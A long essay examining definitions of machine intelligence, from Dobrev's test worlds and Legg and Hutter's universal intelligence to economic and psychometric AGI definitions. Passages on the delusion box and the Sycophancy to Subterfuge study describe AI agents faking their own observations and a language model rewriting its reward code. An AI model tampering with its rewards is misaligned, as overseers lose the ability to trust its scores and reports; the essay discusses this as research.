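The patient ranks first by places because his hospital happens to be in Switzerland. If we judged policies by single lives, we would have to call his policy good, even though it could have left him in a hospital beside a coal mine. A program can also rank high because its circumstances happen to be good.

In the world of resorts and mines, a program could choose by coin toss at each step. Ranked by places, it would need at least 60 resort days to match the human, which would happen about 2.8% of the time. The chance of matching the human in three separate lives is about 1 in 43,000, so the program would soon fail if the test were repeated.

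The resort program scores 100 however often we repeat the test, so we need to test it in worlds where its fixed choice is wrong. In Dobrev's formal version, the ranking always depends on victories and losses, but worlds differ in what produces them. We can therefore turn places and money into two worlds. In the first, a resort day brings a victory and a mine shift brings a loss, and in the second the results are reversed. The resort program always wins in the first world and always loses in the second, so it averages ½, while the learner does well in both.

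The same holds for the whole set of machines in the 2005 version. For every machine there is another of the same size with "victory" and "loss" swapped. A program that ignores its input makes the same moves in both, so its average score over the two is ½. Dobrev therefore gives ½ as the score of the most stupid programs, such as one that repeats a single move forever. A program that scores much less must be losing on purpose.

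Dobrev compares the test to a university entrance exam, which should admit candidates who think logically and not those who guess well. But candidates can also memorise the answers. If the test worlds are known in advance, a programmer can write a "crammer" that stores the right moves for each world. This program would score well without relying on luck but be useless in any other world.

In 2004 Dobrev proposed choosing the shortest program that passes. A crammer's list grows with every new world, while a program that can learn stays the same length, so with enough varied worlds the learner should be shorter. This is plausible, but he did not prove it. Some programs that learn by trying everything are also short but too slow to be useful, so in 2013 he asked for a program that is both short and efficient.

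### The human standard

The coin-tosser does much better when lives are ranked by money. It needs only 40 mine shifts to match the human and gets at least that many about 98% of the time. So a program with no intelligence will almost certainly cope no worse than a human.

The human's score is low because she wasn't trying to earn as much as possible. She presumably likes resorts, or was tired of the mine after 40 shifts. This is normal for people. Dobrev and colleagues point out that we put up with a lot of pain and give up many pleasures for the sake of a greater goal. If we rank lives by any one good, most people will score well below what they could have achieved, and a program that pursues only that good will easily beat them.

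A fair comparison would be with a human who pursues the same chosen good as the program and also starts without knowing what each choice is worth. She would probably score about 99, like the learner, which lost one shift by trying the resort. If she knew from the start that only money counted, she would take 100 shifts, and the learner would fail by one.

Dobrev had already found that he could not use a real human, because a real person eventually dies. From then on, any program does at least as well as she does, so her average over an endless life would be no better than a stupid program's. He therefore imagined an abstract human who is never ill, tired or bored. She would also have to care about winning. Dobrev doesn't mention this in that paper, but he noted in 2018 that a person's result depends on how seriously she takes the task.

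Measuring real people could also set the standard too low if they lack practice or the information is poorly presented. Dobrev gave his students the tic-tac-toe world in which the player sees one square at a time, and they could not cope with it in 45 minutes. He blamed the way he had coded the information, and thought practice with such problems would have helped. In 2018, he added that trained people would write down what happened and look for patterns, while untrained people would probably miss them unless someone presented the information as pictures. The human level therefore depends on which people we test, how long they have and whether they can take notes.

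Humans might also have an unfair advantage. Dobrev imagined a world that gives low scores to anyone recognised as a robot. Scores there depend only on actions, so a program could do well by learning to behave like a human. Dobrev concluded that a program that meets his original definition would also pass the Turing test after some training. He ruled out the possibility that early mistakes would lower the program's scores for ever, since that would make them fatal errors.

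A pass mark of 0.7 avoids all these questions, but only by leaving open why 0.7 is enough. In the version published in 2025, Dobrev says that the comparison with a human makes the definition informal, but that we still need the comparison to decide how much intelligence is enough.

### Altered inputs

Suppose a program in the world of resorts and mines tapes a picture of a Swiss resort over its camera, then works in the mine for all 100 steps. If we rank lives by what the program's camera shows, it scores 100 by places and also earns 100. Without the picture, no program can do so well on both criteria.

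Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets a program replace its observations of the world with any others it chooses. They argued that a program that seeks rewards would use the box to give itself the highest reward at every step. A program that seeks a particular goal would also use the box to make itself observe success, if it recognises success by its observations. A program that seeks knowledge would have no reason to keep using the box, because it can't learn anything new from observations it has made up.

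One reply is that whoever gives the scores should be separate from whoever receives them. Legg and Hutter, who proposed their own measure of machine intelligence, remarked that students who marked their own exams would all get excellent results. Dobrev agrees, and treats scores as part of the world. But even with this separation, a program could interfere with the score before it arrives.

Dobrev's views about people suggest a stronger reply. He regards pain and pleasure as useful instincts that can mislead us, as pain does when a dentist pulls the right tooth, and he thinks that evolution measures human success by survival and reproduction. A drug that removed all pain would not improve a person's score by that standard. In 2026 he used the example of drugs to argue against ranking by pleasure, which would make addicts the most successful people. If we judged programs by what actually happens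 to them, they would gain nothing from the picture over the camera, but Dobrev's 2004 ranking treats the picture as equal to the resort.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Bill Hibbard, 2012) proposed that a program should calculate its success from its model of the world and not directly from its inputs. If the program had just covered its own camera, its model would still place it in the mine. This works only if the model is accurate and someone has specified which part of it represents a resort. Specifying that part may be difficult if the program builds the model itself.

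Programs can interfere with their scores in practice. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been trained to change. It rewrote the code in only 45 of 32,768 trials. The researchers had designed the earlier tasks to encourage cheating, but a version without that training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

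Dobrev's test worlds would not reveal this tendency, because a victory in one of them is just the letter that the machine produces. The letter doesn't stand for a resort or anything else that could be missing. A program that has learned to produce it by any available means has done what the test requires. The tendency becomes a problem when someone uses the program in a world where the score is supposed to represent something.

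### Definitions that use money

Money is a tempting criterion because it is useful for many other purposes. In a 2013 paper, Dobrev explained the human desire for money as a desire for more possible moves. For example, only someone with money can choose whether to buy a boat. He thought a program might sensibly follow the same principle by avoiding situations that leave it few options.

OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The value of this work goes to employers and customers, so the charter in effect ranks programs by their usefulness to others. A program could meet the definition without having a good life by any criterion.

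Whether a program outperforms people at "most" work can depend on whether work is measured by hours or by wages. Suppose an economy consists of 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 a year and 40 bankers who earn $100,000, all working the same hours. A program that outperforms only the cleaners covers 60% of the hours but 23% of the wages, while one that outperforms only the bankers covers 40% of the hours but 77% of the wages.

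Wages also change when programs do the work. If cheap software reduced the bankers' pay to $10,000, banking would account for only 25% of all wages. The program that outperforms bankers would no longer meet the wage-based definition, even though its abilities had not changed. Using wages from a fixed earlier year would prevent this, but somebody would have to choose the year.

Even a version that settled these questions would leave out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, and the ability to learn, which was Dobrev's main concern. The newborn baby in his example has that ability, even though it can't outperform anyone at paid work.

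The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had agreed on a purely financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would achieve it when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This threshold is clear, but profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a program can do. A program that only sorted parcels could reach the threshold if ten million copies each made a profit of $10,000, while a far more capable program might never reach it if competitors gave away something similar.

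A profit threshold is a poor test of whether a machine is intelligent, though it makes sense in a contract between investors, who can use it to determine when they have received what they were promised. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. A panel can consider abilities that profits don't reflect, but its members still need a criterion. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

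OpenAI's *GDPval* (Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) also tries to measure economically valuable work directly, using 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a program's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best program at the time did as well as the expert or better in just under half the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

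This test avoids some of the earlier problems. The human standard is high because the experts were trying to do the task well, and a program can't pass so many different tasks by luck. Money was one factor in choosing which occupations to include, but the graders judged the quality of the work, not what it would earn.

GDPval leaves out physical work, and most of its tasks come with clear instructions and allow a single attempt. Employees often have to find out what a client wants, or notice that they are working on the wrong problem. The test also measures what a program can already do, which Dobrev would call intelligence plus education. He made a similar point about chess, where a specialised program can beat a more intelligent one that is still learning the game. In principle, 44 specialised programs, one for each occupation in the test, could together do very well on GDPval without being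 able to learn another occupation.

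## Defining machine intelligence across many rankings, or without one

A single program that could learn new kinds of work might be more useful than 44 specialised ones. We can define intelligence as this kind of ability by ranking lives in many different ways and measuring how well a program does on average. Alternatively, we can define it only by what a program knows or how it learns, regardless of how well the program does.

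### Averaging over environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the first approach. They drew on definitions by psychologists and other experts to write their own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a program, an animal or a person, and an environment is what Dobrev calls a world. They then turned the definition into a formula:

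Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 12 bits to describe has a quarter of the weight of one that takes 10. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is the weighted sum of its results across environments.

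The formula doesn't specify a goal, because the agent has to learn from its rewards what counts as success. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning $1 if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but another guess may be better if they are biased, and an intelligent agent would notice this after a number of rounds.

The reward, which the agent observes, therefore determines how lives are ranked. In any one environment, a life with a larger total reward ranks higher, but another environment may reward the opposite actions. Each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, which avoids the limits on rewards that depend only on the current step.

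The cap on total reward replaces a discount factor. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 at every step. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose one discount factor to settle such cases, and with the cap, each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

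Averaging also reduces the effect of luck. Imagine a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note you will have learned to say yes, but he shoots anyone who says yes to that one. Someone too dull to see the pattern might say no and survive. Dobrev calls worlds where intelligence is a disadvantage "crooked". He says that in a sense we live in one, but he thinks they are too rare to matter.

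The results for simple agents are plausible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complicated environment. Deep Blue ranks below a basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, and suggest that some learning programs might score nearly as high as people do.

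Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method can find the shortest description of an environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore sought an approximation that could serve as a practical test. One can test an agent in a random sample of environments, much as Dobrev proposed with his Turing machines.

This measure does not solve the problem of altered inputs. Legg and Hutter accept that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards would give itself the maximum, and they compare this to a person taking drugs. They say a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues the rewards would be more accurate, but they included this system in the environment to keep the formula simple.

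### Reversing the rewards

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards to be negative as well as positive. Every environment then has a mirror image, in which each reward has the opposite sign. Every agent also has a mirror image, which acts as the original would if the sign of every reward it received were reversed.

We can apply this to the program that chooses 100 times between a day at a resort and a shift in a mine. In one world, each resort day earns 0.01 and each mine shift earns −0.01. The mirror world reverses these rewards. The learner tries both options once, then repeats whichever earned more.

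| Program | World that rewards resort days | Mirror world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the resort | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Learner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Learner's mirror image | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

As in Dobrev's test, the resort program's good luck in one world cancels its bad luck in the other. The learner responds to the reversed signal, so it does well in both. The learner's mirror image, which repeats whichever option scored lower, does equally badly in both.

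The cancellation works only if the two worlds have equal weight. To ensure this, Alexander and Hutter changed the language for describing environments so that every description begins with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. If the keyword is NEG, the computer reverses the rewards. A world and its mirror image then have descriptions of the same length, and so the same weight.

With such a language, an agent's score is always the negative of its mirror image's score. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score is 0. The corresponding score in Dobrev's test was ½.

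An agent that uses its rewards may or may not score 0, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that a program has learned nothing. Suppose a program tosses a coin at the start of each life and becomes either the learner or the learner's mirror image. It uses its rewards in every life, but its average score is 0.

Symmetry removes the bias between a ranking and its reverse, but not between two rankings of different kinds. Suppose program A averages 0.9 in worlds based on chess and 0.1 in worlds based on finding a route, while program B averages 0.2 and 0.7. If each program scores just as well when the rewards are reversed, adding the mirror worlds changes none of these averages. A ranks first if chess has more than about 46% of the weight, and B ranks first if it has less.

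### How much depends on the weights

It is impossible to give every environment the same weight if there are infinitely many. Dobrev considered a finite version in 2013 and found another problem. If every possible continuation of a life counts equally, the past is no guide to the future. A program that had won 99 times by choosing the resort would be just as likely to lose the next time, so learning would not help. Any useful test therefore has to give some environments more weight than others.

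Legg and Hutter give simpler worlds more weight because preferring the simplest explanation is generally considered rational. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

Even people who agree to favour simple worlds have to choose a language to describe them in. Suppose, with no negative rewards this time, that one world gives 0.01 for each resort day and another gives 0.01 for each mine shift. The resort program earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while the learner earns 0.99 in both. With equal weights, the learner averages 0.99 and the resort program 0.5. But if the second world takes seven more bits to describe in the chosen language, it has 1/128 of the weight of the first. The resort program's weighted average is then about 0.992,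 which is higher than the learner's 0.99.

Changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the thing described. Seven bits were still enough to reverse the order here. Legg and Hutter knew that the order could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It described an environment in which one particular first action brings the highest reward forever and any other brings nothing. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

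They also studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same weights.

Different weights can change the result greatly. Suppose AIXI starts with a strong belief that if it ever departs from some policy, it will receive no reward again. It will follow the policy for as long as it expects even a little reward from it, so it never discovers that the belief is false. If the policy is terrible, AIXI can end up close to the lowest possible score. With other weights, an agent that does nothing can come close to the highest.

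The change of language needed for this can be small. Lengthening ordinary descriptions by about 10 bits is enough to make AIXI follow a policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001.

Dominance doesn't help either, because Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. Wherever two policies first differ, some environment rewards one and punishes the other from then on, so the learner doesn't dominate even a program that always chooses the mine.

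Symmetry is a partial reply. Leike and Hutter had asked what properties a good language should have, and Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one answer. With a symmetric language, an agent that does nothing scores exactly 0, so it cannot rank above agents with positive scores. But we can still rig the weights in favour of an agent that does very little. Suppose the first reward is slightly positive in one world and slightly negative in its mirror image, and all later rewards depend on pressing a left button in the first world and a right button in the second. If these two worlds have nearly all the weight, a program that only uses the sign of the first reward to choose a button will score almost as high as possible.

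We could instead accept only languages that are easy to translate into and out of a standard one, but someone would have to choose the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by making the languages' weights depend on one another, according to how easily each language could imitate the rest, but the weights never stabilize.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI, and its average results approach the best available in the long run, whatever language we use. But it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It may also enter a trap it can't escape, where even the best available result is poor.

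Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the language could be an advantage. If we choose a language in which chess worlds are easy to describe, we can measure intelligence at chess. This is reasonable, but each score is then specific to a particular purpose.

The results about AIXI depend on weights chosen to cause trouble, so they do not show that sensible languages rank real programs differently. We could use Sen's approach to partial rankings and call one program more intelligent than another only if it scores higher in every language we consider reasonable. In the example of the resort and the mine, the learner ranks first as long as the two descriptions differ by no more than six bits, though we would still have to defend that limit.

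### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

The learner's mirror image scores −0.98, but it has to identify the better option to avoid it so reliably. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know as much as someone who gets them all right. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider ignoring the minus sign. They regard the signed and unsigned scores as equally valid, the signed score as a measure of performance and the unsigned score as a measure of how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme.

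They note that ignoring the sign fits better with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012. According to the thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant program might have the goal of curing diseases or of collecting stamps. The thesis doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely in practice.

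Chess gives some support for this. Dobrev points out that we can play to win or to lose, and treats these as two different games. The same ability to foresee an opponent's replies is useful in both.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They think general intelligence, of the kind people have, also includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The godfather, for example, might wonder in prison whether being rich was worth it. We might hesitate to call a program generally intelligent if it could plan a robbery perfectly but could never reflect on its goals in this way.

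A defender of Bostrom can reply that the godfather needs some standard by which to judge his wish to be rich. Perhaps he also wanted to be free and has only noticed that the two desires conflict. A program whose only goal was money would find no such conflict, however long it reflected. Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger if some goals are better than others regardless of what anyone wants, as an objective list theorist might hold. Then a program that never recognized this would be missing an important truth.

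Legg and Hutter cannot test how well an agent judges goals, because their agents cannot reject the reward as a goal. If judging goals well is part of intelligence, someone has to say which judgements are good, and for goals that concern a whole life, that means ranking lives again.

### Dropping success from the definition

Dobrev's 2026 paper takes the second approach. He had long defined AI as a program that does well, but now thinks this describes only some intelligent programs. A program has to be intelligent to succeed in almost any world, but an intelligent program may have other goals. In *True AI Should Be a Loser, Not a Winner*, the slides for a May 2026 talk, he compares the old definition to a university exam. The professor assumes that the students want to pass, but a clever student may decide to fail.

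He compares the old definition to answering the question "What is a building?" with "My house is a building." The answer gives a fair idea but leaves out every other building. He considers this harmless in theory but thinks it matters a great deal in practice, because we will soon have to choose which intelligent program to live with, and the successful ones would be a bad choice.

Dobrev supports this with two examples of successful people. An addict ranks first by pleasure because he feels plenty of it and hardly any pain. When the ranking is by money, first place goes to someone unscrupulous who cares only about profit. We would want to keep away from both, and Dobrev thinks we would also want to keep away from a program that blindly pursues any kind of gain.

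The claim about addicts is doubtful even for a hedonist. Drugs wear off, and many addicts suffer badly from withdrawal, illness and the loss of other pleasures. The example works better with an imaginary drug that has none of these effects, which would resemble Nozick's experience machine.

The example of money is more convincing, and the godfather fits it well. But Dobrev objects to unscrupulous people because they are unpleasant and dangerous to be near. That objection concerns other people's lives, so it doesn't show that money is a bad measure of how well unscrupulous people's own lives went, or that they lack intelligence.

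His new definition of AI is a program that "knows what is happening and can predict the future developments sufficiently well". He recovers the old definition by adding the condition that the program always chooses the action it expects to bring the most success. Without this condition, several other kinds of program qualify.

One kind, which Dobrev calls masochists, seeks the lowest score. We can turn any successful program into one by multiplying its scores by −1, so there are as many masochists as successful programs. Another program understands everything but doesn't care, and acts at random. A third is merely curious, and experiments to gather information. Dobrev connects this program with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals except perhaps curiosity and would avoid dangerous experiments. He also imagines a sage in a cave who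 meets his basic needs and then stops looking for more. A programmer could imitate the sage by asking a program to reach a certain minimum reward instead of the maximum.

### Which predictions matter

Dobrev tries to prove that a successful program must be able to predict. Suppose you have to choose between two restaurants with equally good food, and your acquaintance Pesho will be at one of them. If you don't care whether you meet him, you can choose well without knowing where he will be. If the scores were different, meeting him might be important. Dobrev argues that because we don't know which world the program will enter or what will matter there, it must also be able to predict things that don't seem to matter.

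This argument relies on the many possible rankings a program might face, and it leaves open how much each prediction counts. Suppose one program is right about the food 90% of the time and about Pesho 50% of the time, while another is right about the food 60% of the time and about Pesho 90% of the time. The second program leads by 75% to 70% if both questions count equally, but the first leads by 77% to 70% if the food counts twice as much.

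We could also ask endless other questions about a meal, such as how many crumbs will fall on the floor. A program that predicted crumbs perfectly and nothing else would be right about many things. We would not call it intelligent, because we think most of those things are unimportant.

An older proposal also measures prediction without requiring success. Mahoney suggested in 1999 that a test of how well a program compresses text could replace the Turing test. A program that can predict the next letter needs fewer bits to store it. When Legg and Hutter described this test in 2007, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1. This gives "well enough" an exact meaning, but someone has to choose the text. A young child knows a lot about getting along in the world, but hardly any of that knowledge would help her compress an encyclopedia.

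Dobrev sets no threshold of this kind. He thinks today's large language models predict well, but not well enough, and do so without understanding what is happening. He therefore also requires a program to know what is happening, which he explains as having a model of the world. By his own argument, no program can predict well enough without such a model, so the extra condition excludes no additional programs. He says he includes it to make the requirement explicit. We can't check his claim about language models without a threshold or a test for understanding.

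He also objects to describing worlds by computer programs, as Hutter does, because a small change can stop a program from working, and because worlds contain chance and other agents. But Legg and Hutter's set of worlds allows chance, because they require only that the probabilities be computable. It includes, for example, a world in which someone tosses a fair coin for ever. Dobrev's point about small changes seems stronger, because a program that keeps learning needs a description of the world that it can revise a little at a time.

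### Finding an intelligence that never shows

The program that understands everything and acts at random is the hardest case for the new definition. Dobrev admits that an outside observer could not distinguish it from a device that produces random actions. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence.

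Dobrev proposes looking inside the program to see what it knows, which he compares to using electroencephalography on a person. But the patients who showed covert awareness on such tests had to cooperate by imagining a task when asked, and a program that didn't care would have no reason to do so.

We would then have to interpret its memory without its help. Suppose an engineer finds a long string of numbers there and writes software that turns them into accurate weather forecasts. The numbers may contain a model of the weather, or the engineer's software may be producing the forecasts without using any information from them. She could check by giving the software random numbers instead. If the forecasts stay just as good, they did not come from the program.

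A better test might be to connect the program's model to a simple device that chooses actions. If the device does well both when we reward resort days and when we reward mine shifts, the model must correctly predict what each choice leads to, even if the program never used those predictions. But to run the test, we would have to choose a set of worlds and rewards, as Legg and Hutter do.

### Learning with limited means

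Dobrev lists Pei Wang and Hutter among those who independently arrived at the old definition. Wang's 1995 version differs in an important way, because it defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, a program that tries every possible move on an unlimited computer may succeed without being intelligent.

Legg and Hutter think this condition is either unnecessary or wrong. If resources are always limited, there is no need to mention it. If someone discovered an enormously more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

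The rat example shows that we don't divide ability by brain size. Wang doesn't need to claim that we should, because he can call both the rat and the person intelligent for managing with too little time and knowledge. His disagreement with Legg and Hutter is clearer for a machine that looks up every answer in a gigantic table. They accept that it is intelligent if it succeeds in enough environments. Wang's condition suggests that it isn't, since the machine has nothing to work out.

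Wang's definition has no scores, but we still need to know what counts as adapting. Legg and Hutter remark about tests for animals that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if we measured success by survival, the obvious criterion, or by number of offspring.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it had seen. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a game, one after 10 rounds of practice and the other after 10,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. If the first had been programmed with the winning moves, the comparison would be unfair.

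Chollet's definition rewards learning more directly than a final score does. The resort program beat the learner by 100 to 98 when places counted, but it would get no credit under a measure of learning because it acquired no skill. But Chollet's measure applies "over a scope of tasks", and someone has to choose that scope. If one program learns games quickly and another learns languages quickly, their order depends on how many tasks of each kind we include.

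Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of machine intelligence by whether an AI must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks are everything, everything humans can do, or only the important ones. They think humans are specialists who can't see their own limits. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but ordinary computers beat him easily.

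They object that no agent could do well in all computable environments, because a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This is a good objection to making such an agent the goal of research, but a weaker one to measuring intelligence across all these environments, since a few simple environments can have most of the weight and we can compare two agents without either being perfect.

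Goldfeder and colleagues also say it is contradictory to call an intelligence general if it is limited to human tasks. They prefer an AI that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do" and can fill gaps where humans have no ability. They would measure progress towards it by speed of learning. But people can disagree about whether chess is important, so this definition also needs a choice of tasks.

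### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take their tasks from psychology. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10%, and deliberately leave out physical skills and economic value.

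| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
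| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. If the first three abilities counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's total would rise to 74%. If storing new memories counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the total would fall to about 32%.

No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 does at least as well on all ten abilities and better on seven. The weights also make no difference to whether a program is an AGI, since it has to get full marks for every ability. They affect only how close a program seems to be to AGI and how programs with different strengths rank.

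The list of abilities matters more. If Hendrycks and colleagues had included motor skills, a program without a body could not reach 100%. They left them out because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. That is sensible, though a surgeon or a dancer might find the two harder to separate.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes two objections to any human standard. People differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, and human abilities are suited to a narrow range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues largely answer the first objection by specifying a well-educated adult. The second still applies, but it matters only if we expect the standard to measure problem-solving in general, and they want to know how closely an AI matches a person.

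*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also credits them with a clear standard, but finds another gap. They don't say whether it is enough for a program to do each task when asked. An educated adult can also decide for herself what needs doing, and the theory behind the ten abilities leaves out this kind of independence.

Specialised programs are a problem for tests of human abilities too. Legg and Hutter point out that a machine could get a respectable IQ score by combining separate programs for number sequences, shapes and analogies. Testing for the ten abilities offers some protection, because they include storing new information and inferring unstated rules from feedback, and a collection of programs that could do neither would fail.

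### Whether the remaining choices are about well-being

All these definitions require someone to choose environments, predictions, tasks or abilities, and usually how much each counts. They can make these choices without considering the program's well-being. If we found out that no program ever feels or wants anything, GPT-5 would still get 57%, and the learner would still beat the resort program when both worlds counted equally. By contrast, the patient's place in the ranking changed when we asked whether he was aware of the mountains. The reward in Legg and Hutter's formula sets the agent's goal, but it need not be good for the agent.

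We can therefore measure a program's intelligence without a theory of what makes its life go well. Readers can easily miss this because Dobrev used the phrase "the meaning of life" both for people who prefer resorts to mines and for programs that receive the letter for victory.

Some of the choices concern human well-being. Goldfeder and colleagues count only important tasks, and many tasks, such as diagnosing an illness, are important because of what they do for people. A hedonist and an objective list theorist might disagree about whether proving a theorem nobody will use is important. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that psychologists had found in people, and that choice doesn't require a view about whether those abilities make anyone's life better.

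Human well-being is also central to Dobrev's question about which intelligent program we should live with. He believes we will have only one chance to choose, because the first true AI will create the next one and pass on its goals. He compares building it to boarding an aeroplane with a one-way ticket after thinking about the wings and engine but hardly at all about the rudder or the destination. Even people who reject the idea that the first AI will control all later ones need to decide what they want from it. The sage in the cave might be safe because he stops when he has enough, but he might also stop before finding a treatment for the patient.
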